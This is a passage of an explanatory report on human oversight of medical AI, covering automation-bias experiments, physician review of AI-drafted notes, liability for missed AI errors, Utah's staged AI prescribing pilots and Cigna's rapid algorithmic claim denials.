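The participants' task was to classify heart sounds with the AI as an aid, and their instructions did not include monitoring the system as a separate job. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and providers are better placed to spot a malfunction because they can track the AI's outputs over many patients, which is a task for the systemic layer of oversight.

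### Why deciding first did not help

Cognitive forcing is supposed to keep the AI's answer from shaping the physician's own. It seems to have done so in this experiment, since participants' first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. But problems arose when the AI disagreed with them and they had to choose which answer to believe.

Participants' confidence in their first answers fell from block to block, although the answers got no worse. Their trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to blame their own judgement for disagreements with the AI.

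In the last block, the AI contradicted every correct first answer and confirmed every wrong one, so changing an answer to match the AI could only make a correct answer wrong. The group that decided first finished that block at 52%, little better than guessing, and the group that saw the AI first finished at 65%. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap could be chance, so the result is better read as showing no benefit from deciding first than as proof that it does harm.

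Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that a clinician who decides first and then checks the AI avoids the problem only when the two agree. When they disagree, the clinician still has to either treat the AI as a knowledgeable colleague or ignore it.

A much larger experiment, however, supports forming a judgment before seeing the AI's. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, even physicians, deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

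Both results may be right. An experienced doctor can check an AI's explanation against what they know, but the heart-sound AI gave only a verdict of normal or abnormal. Nearly half of the participants in the heart-sound study also had no professional experience. Deciding first probably helps most when people have good reason to stand by their first answer, which a student who has heard a faint murmur through headphones may not have.

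The heart-sound study has other limitations that make it hard to generalise. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue could explain some of the decline, although the steady accuracy of the first answers suggests otherwise. The last block introduced both the mismatched images and the total failure, so it is unclear which of them affected participants. Real malfunctions may be subtler or intermittent. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. A physician with both would have more ways to catch a mistake, but would also be busier and more tired. Experience made no difference to the results, but the comparison included only 11 experienced physicians, from various specialties, and could easily have missed a real effect.

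### How far expertise protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, the experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues mentioned earlier, tested the effect of experience more directly. Radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is, and a supposed AI suggested a grade for each one. It was right on the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

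| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did barely better than the least experienced when the AI was right, but more than twice as well when it was wrong. Even so, they got most of the cases wrong when the AI erred. A hospital with a good AI could therefore see almost no difference in overall accuracy between radiologists who could catch its errors and those who could not.

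The exact figures may not carry over to practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that readers saw suggestions from a simulated product. The experiment may also understate the problem, because an AI that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases would give its readers far more practice at catching errors than a good one does.

Eye-tracking suggests that wrong AI advice can draw physicians' attention away from cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. Readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the unflagged cancers less often and for less time. Their skill at judging a suspicious area is of little use if the AI's advice leads them not to look at it.

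Experience protected physicians better in the skin study. Primary care physicians stayed accurate when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred noticeably more to wrong advice. Laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% with a correct explanation and fell by about 21% with an incorrect one. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance among 111 novice medical students, with misleading explanations making their diagnoses worse and correct ones bringing no significant improvement.

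More specialised training may help too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 breast-imaging simulation, found that the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among residents at the higher level of training as among those at the lower level. This large effect comes from only 20 residents, who read written descriptions instead of images.

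The people who are worst at spotting an AI's errors often have the most to gain from its help. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. A hospital that gives the AI to junior doctors because they need it most is also relying on the doctors least able to oversee it. It could have a specialist review their cases, but that would use some of the specialist time the AI was meant to save.

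Training in AI seems to protect physicians against AI errors less than clinical experience does. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 73.3% for that group and 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

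Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. It does show that a large problem remains after 20 hours of training, even when physicians are free to ignore the AI. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians did even worse. They found only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and they did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

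### Notes, messages and discharge summaries

Many physicians now oversee AI by editing its drafts. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation with 20 primary care physicians in which an AI drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

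In a trial in a paediatric emergency department, doctors had mixed success at catching AI errors in discharge summaries, the documents that families take home. The trial prompted reports in October 2026 that doctors were missing such errors. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) gives results for 117 children, 58 of whom had a summary drafted by an AI. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the AI had added but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, and families understood the AI-drafted documents about as well as the conventional ones.

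The overall detection rate for those two kinds of error was 55%, but the rate for each kind was far from that average. The doctor had just seen the child, so an invented symptom or instruction would probably stand out. A wrong expansion replaces a few letters with a plausible medical phrase, so people overlook it. Doctors had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, which would look like careful review to a hospital that only counted edits. Yesil recommends comparing the AI's drafts with the signed versions to see which errors survive. For abbreviations, a hospital could also keep an approved list and have software check every expansion against it, since people are bad at this task.

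Some evidence favours physician review more clearly. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors may be easier to catch than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's errors tend to read well. Omissions are also harder to spot, since the reviewer has to remember what is not on the page.

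Physicians also correct details that an AI is unlikely to get right from a conversation alone. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often changed names, drug doses and test details. But editing can also remove useful material. In a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes reported by JUCM, notes that physicians wrote with AI help were better than notes they wrote alone, but slightly less complete than the AI's unedited drafts (4.23 out of 5, compared with 4.34). This may not be a loss, since readers may prefer a shorter note.

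Review also takes time, and hospitals often buy these tools to save it. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Physicians usually check the draft from memory after the patient has left, sometimes after seeing several similar patients. If the hospital expects scribes to save time, physicians also have a reason to skim. Preston and colleagues suggest that in some settings the AI should help clinicians recall and organise information, while clinicians write the important judgements themselves.

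### Reviewing a better diagnostician

In most of these experiments the physician could have been right without the AI, but that is becoming a less realistic assumption. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

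Later trials have been more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that one trial found a modest improvement in physicians' performance, and that the benefits may be larger when physicians receive training or use the AI in a collaborative workflow.

Since then the gap between AI and physicians has widened, at least on the hardest cases. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported that the company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

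Suppose a physician and an AI with those scores work through the same 100 very hard cases. The AI gets 17 wrong. At best, the physician gets all 17 of those right, plus 19 that the AI also gets right. In the other 64 cases, the AI is right and the physician is wrong. So even in this best case, a physician who always preferred their own diagnosis would fix 17 errors and create 64. The error-rate formula for yes/no decisions leads to the same conclusion.

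Therefore a physician in this position should not override the AI merely because they would have diagnosed something else. But checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A generalist who would never have thought of a rare disease can still look it up, see which findings would rule it out and order the test that confirms it. If the AI names a disease that always causes a rash and the patient has never had one, the physician can object without great diagnostic skill.

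The physician may also have information that the AI lacks. The cases in the Microsoft study were simulated, so physicians had no patient to examine. In a clinic, the recorded history may be wrong, or a drug list may be from the patient's previous admission. A physician can catch errors caused by bad inputs even when the AI reasons better, as the child-welfare hotline workers could when they had other information about a family. Lawton and colleagues give the example of a clinician who overrides a system's recommendation of insulin, which was based on coded records, after considering the patient's circumstances and wishes. In such a case, the recommendation may be wrong for that patient even if the AI's medical reasoning is faultless.

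An AI's sources are harder to check than they look. Ashoo separates three tasks: confirming that the references exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, judging whether the AI has interpreted them properly, and deciding whether its conclusion follows for this patient. The first is quick. The second requires knowing the research, and the third may require the physician to rebuild the whole argument, in which case the AI has saved little work. Physicians will have to reserve that effort for a few decisions, such as those that are dangerous or hard to reverse.

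Lawton and colleagues would have the AI predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood sugar and risk of a heart attack, instead of recommending insulin. The physician and patient would then decide together. This makes better use of what the physician knows about the patient, but it does not solve the problem of errors, because a physician who cannot tell that a recommendation is wrong may not be able to tell that a prediction is wrong either. Smith, Birchley and Ives raise this point in their 2023 paper on responsibility, *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*.

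### Who answers for a missed error

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US boards that license and discipline physicians, published a policy on AI. The policy, as quoted by Ashoo, holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. The Federation accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but says they must still interpret the output and justify what they do with it.

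Lawton and colleagues argue that rules like this can turn clinicians into "liability sinks", which absorb legal liability as a heat sink absorbs heat. The idea is close to the moral crumple zone, but is more specific about the law. Their argument has four main premises:

1. The clinician formally makes the decision. Guidance from NHS England requires a health professional to take the final decision, and notes that this person may be legally accountable for it.
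2. The clinician has limited ability to judge the AI. They may not know, for instance, that a diabetes system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its recommendations may make them doubt their own assessment.
3. The clinician is the easiest person to sue. A negligence claim against a doctor needs less evidence than a claim that software was defective, and the doctor's employer can afford to pay.
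4. The clinician can rarely pass the liability on. English law lets them seek a contribution from the developer, but they would first have to show that the developer was liable, and the developer's contract may exclude such claims.

If all four are true, the clinician is held responsible for errors they had little control over. Lawton and colleagues expect some clinicians to respond by switching the AI off, and patients would then also lose whatever benefit it brings.

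The experiments support the second premise for some errors and some people. The premise is strong for a medical student using an AI that misses murmurs, and weaker for an experienced primary care physician looking at a rash. It is also weak for discharge summaries, where doctors usually catch invented statements. A rule that holds physicians responsible for every AI error ignores these differences, as would a rule that holds them responsible for none.

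Whether the third premise holds depends on the country. Lawton and colleagues describe England and Wales, where the Consumer Protection Act of 1987 appears not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. The Act also judges a product as it was when supplied, so a later faulty update may not count. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, according to Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in some circumstances can presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove. Patients may therefore find it easier to pursue a provider in the EU than under the English law that Lawton and colleagues describe.

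The directive does not cover a hospital that uses a sound product badly, for example by installing a triage model without training staff or testing it on local patients. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims, but in 2025 it listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims still depend on national law.

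Smith and colleagues reject two arguments for leaving responsibility with the clinician. One is that it hardly matters who is liable as long as the patient is compensated, and the employer usually pays. They reply that a lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally even when someone else pays. A developer that never pays also has less reason to fix its product. Lawton and colleagues add that in English law the employer's liability normally depends on a finding that the clinician was at fault.

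The other argument is that judging advice is part of the job of the clinician in charge. Doctors have always had to weigh laboratory results and colleagues' opinions, and a doctor who acts on bad advice is responsible for failing to notice that it was bad. Smith and colleagues reply that this assumes the clinician can notice. A doctor can question a colleague about their reasoning, but many AI systems provide no explanation that a doctor can test. Hospitals also buy these systems because they can find things that clinicians cannot, so a surprising recommendation may be either a mistake or a correct finding that the clinician would have missed.

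This reply is strong, but it does not rule out a third reason to keep physicians responsible, which is that they might check less carefully if someone else paid for mistakes. Preston and colleagues cite research across several industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability is a workable remedy for automation bias. But participants in most of the experiments described here worked on simulated or past cases, where mistakes could not lead to a lawsuit or harm a patient. Those experiments therefore provide little evidence about how physicians' own liability affects how carefully they check.

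The risk of liability can change medical decisions before anyone sues. Madeira and colleagues describe a psychiatrist whose system rates a patient's suicide risk as low. If the psychiatrist follows the rating and the patient dies, a court may ask why they relied on it. If they go against an AI recommendation and harm follows, a court may have to decide whether this was sound judgement or neglect of an available tool. In an Italian survey of 254 psychiatrists, most already reported practising defensively because of legal pressure. A psychiatrist under this pressure may choose the decision that is easiest to defend over the one best for the patient.

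Some proposals would make developers share responsibility for these errors with clinicians. Lawton and colleagues cite a scheme in which both would pay into a common insurance pool. This would compensate patients without a long dispute about fault, but unless premiums reflected each company's record, a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one. Smith and colleagues would instead give developers a duty of care towards patients, because developers choose to influence clinical decisions and can foresee some of the consequences. Smith and colleagues also doubt that clinicians are always free to refuse the AI, since hospitals, insurers and patients may all expect them to use it.

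Madeira and colleagues divide responsibility according to who controlled the cause of the harm and could have prevented it. Developers would answer for design, testing and foreseeable misuse. Hospitals would answer for choosing the system, testing it locally, training staff, monitoring it and providing a way to escalate problems. Clinicians would answer for their judgement about each patient, and in high-stakes cases would record why they followed or overrode the AI.

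This fits the rule that people should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A physician has authority over the single decision, but usually none over which model the hospital buys or when the provider updates it. Under this division, the emergency doctors would be responsible for a discharge summary that described an examination they never performed. The hospital would be responsible for abbreviations that its software kept expanding wrongly, particularly after an audit showed that doctors miss most of these errors. If a heart-sound system failed after a faulty update, the provider and the hospital that was supposed to monitor the system would bear most of the responsibility, though a physician who ignored a murmur they had clearly heard would still bear some.

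Many court cases would be less clear-cut than these, and Madeira and colleagues expect that several parties will often share the fault. They present their division of responsibility as a proposal, not settled law. Until legislators or courts adopt something like it, physicians who sign off on an AI's work have to assume they will be held responsible for it. If an AI worked with no physician nearby, an injured patient would not have the most obvious person to sue, and Lawton and colleagues expect such systems to test the law. Utah has already approved AI prescribing pilots in which physician review loosens in stages.

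## Utah's AI prescribing pilots and their staged physician review

Utah lets companies test AI systems that its licensing rules would otherwise forbid. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates a one-year agreement with each company, and the agency that regulates the profession must also sign it. The first medical agreement went to Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI writes new prescriptions for acne. In both pilots, physicians approve every prescription at first and check fewer as evidence accumulates.

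### How the two systems prescribe

Doctronic's service went live in January 2026. It covers 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. If a renewal fits the guidelines, the software sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, but it can renew blood thinners, diabetes drugs and antidepressants, and a careless renewal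 of any of these can do real harm.

Nolla's drugs are milder. Its app uses photographs of the face and structured medical questions to choose among preapproved creams and gels. It costs from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Under the "hard stops" listed in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system refuses patients or passes them to a physician if they are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne or a condition that makes the drugs unsafe.

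Accounts of Nolla's stages differ:

| Pilot and source | Before the prescription goes out | After it has gone out | Long-term check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original agreement | Every renewal for the first 250 patients | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |
| Nolla, as Bruce reports | Every prescription for the first 100 patients | Every decision up to the 500th patient | A weekly sample |
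| Nolla, state FAQ | Every prescription, by two independent physicians | Weekly review | At least 10%, monthly |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) matches Bruce's outline and adds that the second-stage reviews are daily. According to the FAQ, a pilot can leave the first stage only after physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, with no missed hard stops, "across hundreds of cases". A hundred patients would produce hundreds of cases only if most of them needed several prescriptions, so the FAQ may be describing a general model for pilots of this kind.

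### What each stage can prevent

The first stage is the only one in which a physician reviews the AI's prescriptions before patients receive them. If the AI mistakes rosacea for acne, the physician can refuse the prescription before the patient uses a cream that might irritate their skin. Even in this stage, the physician mostly sees what the AI collected, so both will probably miss a pregnancy that the patient did not mention.

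In the second stage, the physician discovers mistakes after the pharmacy has the order. A daily review may be soon enough for an acne cream, because the physician can call the patient after one or two applications. A week's delay is worse, and for a blood thinner even a day could matter. Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for these reviews. The state later wrote that they would happen "soon after" the prescription goes out.

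The pharmacist is then the only person who can stop a Doctronic renewal before the patient takes the drug. Each renewal is labeled as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician. That option is useful, but pharmacists are better placed to spot a wrong dose or a dangerous drug combination than a missing blood test.

In the third stage, physicians don't see most errors. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong. Physicians check a tenth of them and catch half of the errors they see. In an average month, ten prescriptions are wrong, and the review has about a 39% chance of catching at least one. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 5%, that chance would be about 92%. The review can therefore reveal a sudden failure fairly quickly, but it does little to protect individual patients.

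At every stage of the pilots, some cases go to a physician. Doctronic's AI must escalate when it finds conflicting information, a more recent prescription with a different dose, or signs of a complication, and a patient can ask for a physician at any point. Nolla's patients can request a free video or phone consultation at any hour. The state can also tighten review again. After a critical failure or severe adverse event, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving everything.

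### What a clean run proves

Suppose physicians review 100 of the AI's prescriptions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, and one case's outcome does not affect another's, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − p)^100. At an error rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%. A clean run of 100 therefore rules out an error rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence. For n cases, the bound comes from

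(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 500 clean cases the bound is about 0.6%. These are upper limits, and the AI may be much better than that.

But the formula assumes that the physician notices every error. If the physician's detection rate is h, each case has a probability of only ph of producing an error that anyone notices, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(nh)

| Clean cases | Reviewer catches every error | Catches half | Catches a quarter |
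|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% | 0.96% |

A reviewer who approves everything will give any AI a perfect record, so that record is no evidence of the AI's quality. In the study Ashoo describes, junior clinicians found 15.8% of false statements. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, 100 cases with no errors found would put an upper bound of about 19% on the AI's error rate.

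This matters most when Nolla's AI moves to the second stage and begins prescribing to 400 more people before a physician reviews the prescriptions. At an error rate of 3%, 12 of them would get a wrong prescription, and at 6%, 24 would. The true numbers are probably lower, but a first stage with no errors could not rule these out. The state can reasonably accept that risk for acne creams, but it would be much harder to justify for blood thinners.

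Utah's standard is 95% agreement, so the pilot could advance even if physicians objected to five of the first 100 prescriptions. The true rate of objections might then be as high as 10%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier real-world cases, so the AI may have met the state's threshold before the pilot began. Not every disagreement is an error, since two good physicians may prefer different creams.

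The ban on missed hard stops is stricter, but it rests on fewer cases than it seems to, because only patients who should have triggered a hard stop count. If ten of the first 100 applicants were pregnant and the AI stopped all ten, its true rate of missing pregnancies could still be as high as 26%.

Doctronic had a similar problem with its drug list. Its original first phase covered 250 patients in total, little more than one for each drug. If five patients took a drug with a 45% error rate, there was still a 5% chance of seeing no errors. The state now requires 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can advance. This is an improvement, but one risky drug can still go unnoticed in a group with many safe ones. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

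Any such bound applies only to the version of the system that physicians tested. Doctronic's agreement provides for "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes to train the AI further. This training may well improve the system, but after a substantial update, the earlier clean cases are weaker evidence about the new version.

### Doctronic's early results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports Doctronic's first results, which cover five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the remaining 9%. For every 100 requests, the AI acting alone would have sent the pharmacy six or seven renewals that a physician would have held back. It also escalated about nine requests that physicians thought it could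 have handled.

These disagreements may not have been dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, mentions no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower. Doctronic supplied that analysis, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

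That comparison makes 91% look better, since no AI can agree with every physician when physicians disagree with each other. But it is weak evidence of the detection rate. If the AI doesn't ask about a symptom, two physicians reading the same history can agree with the AI and each other, and all three can be wrong.

Doctronic's benchmarks track agreement, escalations, customer satisfaction and speed, but not how many errors the reviewers catch. The company could measure this by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations into the first-stage cases, with software to block any that a physician approved. Nolla's two reviewers could provide a rougher check if neither saw the other's answers. If one found ten errors and the other found four of those ten, the second reviewer's detection rate would be about 40%. This method works only when there are errors to find, and would overstate the rate if both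 physicians tended to miss the same errors.

### Who reviews and who is liable

Doctronic's reviewers must hold a Utah medical licence and be trained in the program. The FAQ requires a Utah licence for Nolla's reviewers too, but does not mention dermatology. Zaid Fadul, a member of Nolla's oversight team, is also the company's chief medical adviser. Company physicians know the product well, but their employer gains if the pilot moves to the next stage, which is a good reason for outsiders to recheck some of their decisions.

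Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, even if no physician has read it. In Doctronic's third phase, at least 90% of prescriptions would go unread by a physician. The Division of Professional Licensing, Utah's licensing agency, has agreed not to discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to the clinician, who could not have caught an error in a renewal they did not review. But the agreement is hard to reconcile with the FAQ, which describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched".

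The waiver does not stop patients from suing. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-policy scholar who sits on the state's advisory group, argued in a commentary that Doctronic's contract was unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is clearer because it bars the company's terms of service from disclaiming or limiting its liability for harm from the AI's outputs. The state also requires companies to insure against such claims or cover them from their own funds. An injured patient should therefore have someone able to pay, but a court may still have to divide the blame between the company and the physician whose name is on the prescription. Without such a division, that physician could become the "liability sink"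 that Lawton and colleagues warn about.

### The dispute over loosening review

The case for the pilots begins with a shortage of physicians. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal, and patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. The proposal also notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. An AI that asks every patient about side effects could be more careful than a busy doctor who clicks "approve". Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped the pilot would show where AI can cut costs and widen access in "low-risk interactions".

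The state has not yet shown that patients benefit. Its status page describes the evidence as anecdotal, because the state scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. That order makes sense for safety, but the state may have to decide whether to loosen review before it knows what patients would gain.

Utah's medical board learned of Doctronic's pilot only after it had gone live. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that renewal is a clinical decision and that patients who keep refilling a drug without reassessment may stay on a poor treatment for years. The state declined the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), noting that a physician still reviewed every renewal. That addresses the concern about the first phase but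 not the later phases, which the board had most reason to fear. The board has since set up a working group that comments on proposals before approval.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, argued in a June letter to the board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, an objection the arithmetic supports. It also warned that reviewers may trust the AI too much. It wants independent evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems before any renewal goes out without a physician's approval.

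The American Medical Association objects that the AI lacks the full clinical context, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. More review of the same kind would not fix that, because the reviewer may lack the context too. Access to the patient's health record would help both the AI and the reviewer. In a May memorandum, the state examined whether to require this access, and its slides for the board list better access among the improvements to the pilot.

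Outside testers also reported ways someone might manipulate Doctronic's system. The state judged that the safeguards protect typical users and prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. Finding no errors among ordinary patients reveals little about the risk of manipulation, since few of them will be trying to fool the AI.

Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic's founders hope to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, and the state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. Federal law may limit such expansion. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal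 review.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, would prefer common standards for licensing AI, like those for doctors. Utah is considering something similar, including a supervised "digital residency". The length of the residency should depend on the drug and on the reviewers. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000, an AI would need about 3,000 cases with no errors found if its reviewer catches every error, or about 6,000 if the reviewer catches half.

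## Insurance doctors who sign algorithmic denials

In Utah, a physician's name can appear on a prescription that no physician has read. Patients have accused US health insurers of a similar practice, in which software in effect decides to refuse payment and a doctor signs the denial.

Health plans generally pay only for medically necessary care, and insurers check this through utilization review. They can do so before treatment, during a stay in a hospital or nursing home, or after the bill arrives. Traditionally, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it. Software can reject a claim for a billing error without a doctor's involvement, as Medicare's does. But many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, which protects patients from an insurer that saves money by refusing. Regulators expect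 the doctor to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use their own expertise.

### Cigna's PxDx

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by the newsroom ProPublica with The Capitol Forum, describes how one of the largest US insurers cut the time doctors spent on that review to almost nothing. Cigna listed the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis in a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". When a claim pairs a test with a diagnosis that is not on the list, the software marks it for denial and a medical director signs the denial. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who estimated that 50 denials took ten seconds. PxDx is a simple matching rule, but the doctor's job is still to catch the cases it gets wrong, as it would be for someone overseeing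 a more sophisticated system.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total, according to company documents that ProPublica reviewed. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Spending even a minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, more than six times what a full-time doctor works in two months.

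The people who signed were qualified doctors, and one had been a medical director at Cigna for over 30 years. But former Cigna doctors said that they signed without opening the patient's file, and that the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. Cigna also measured its medical directors on speed, sending them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared. The doctors had the skill to oversee the system but lacked the information and time to do it.

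Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, even though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's mistake shows that access to a patient's records does not guarantee a good review.

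Cigna had a financial reason to keep the doctor's part small. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company had paid many cheap claims instead. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, which it estimated would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, probably less than the cost of a full review, so the denials would save money only if the doctor did very little. Some executives worried that the system fell into a legal grey zone, but a former official said that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

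The remaining check was the patient's right to appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If wrongly denied patients appealed no more often than anyone else, even a perfect appeals process would correct just one error in 20. Appeals are even rarer across the industry. Rogin, reporting for PBS News, cites federal data showing that patients appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021. Patients therefore bear most of the cost of wrong denials by paying the bills themselves.

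### What 1.2 seconds proves

Average review time limits how much reading anyone can have done. If the average is m seconds, the share of cases that received at least t seconds cannot be larger than m/t. For an average of 1.2 seconds:

| Time spent on a case | Largest possible share of cases |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 12% |
| 1 minute or more | 2% |
| 5 minutes or more | 0.4% |

At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, at most 1,200 of the 300,000 claims could have had a five-minute review. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but even if the true average were ten times as long, no more than 4% of claims could have had five minutes. Both limits are generous because they assume that the other claims got no time at all.

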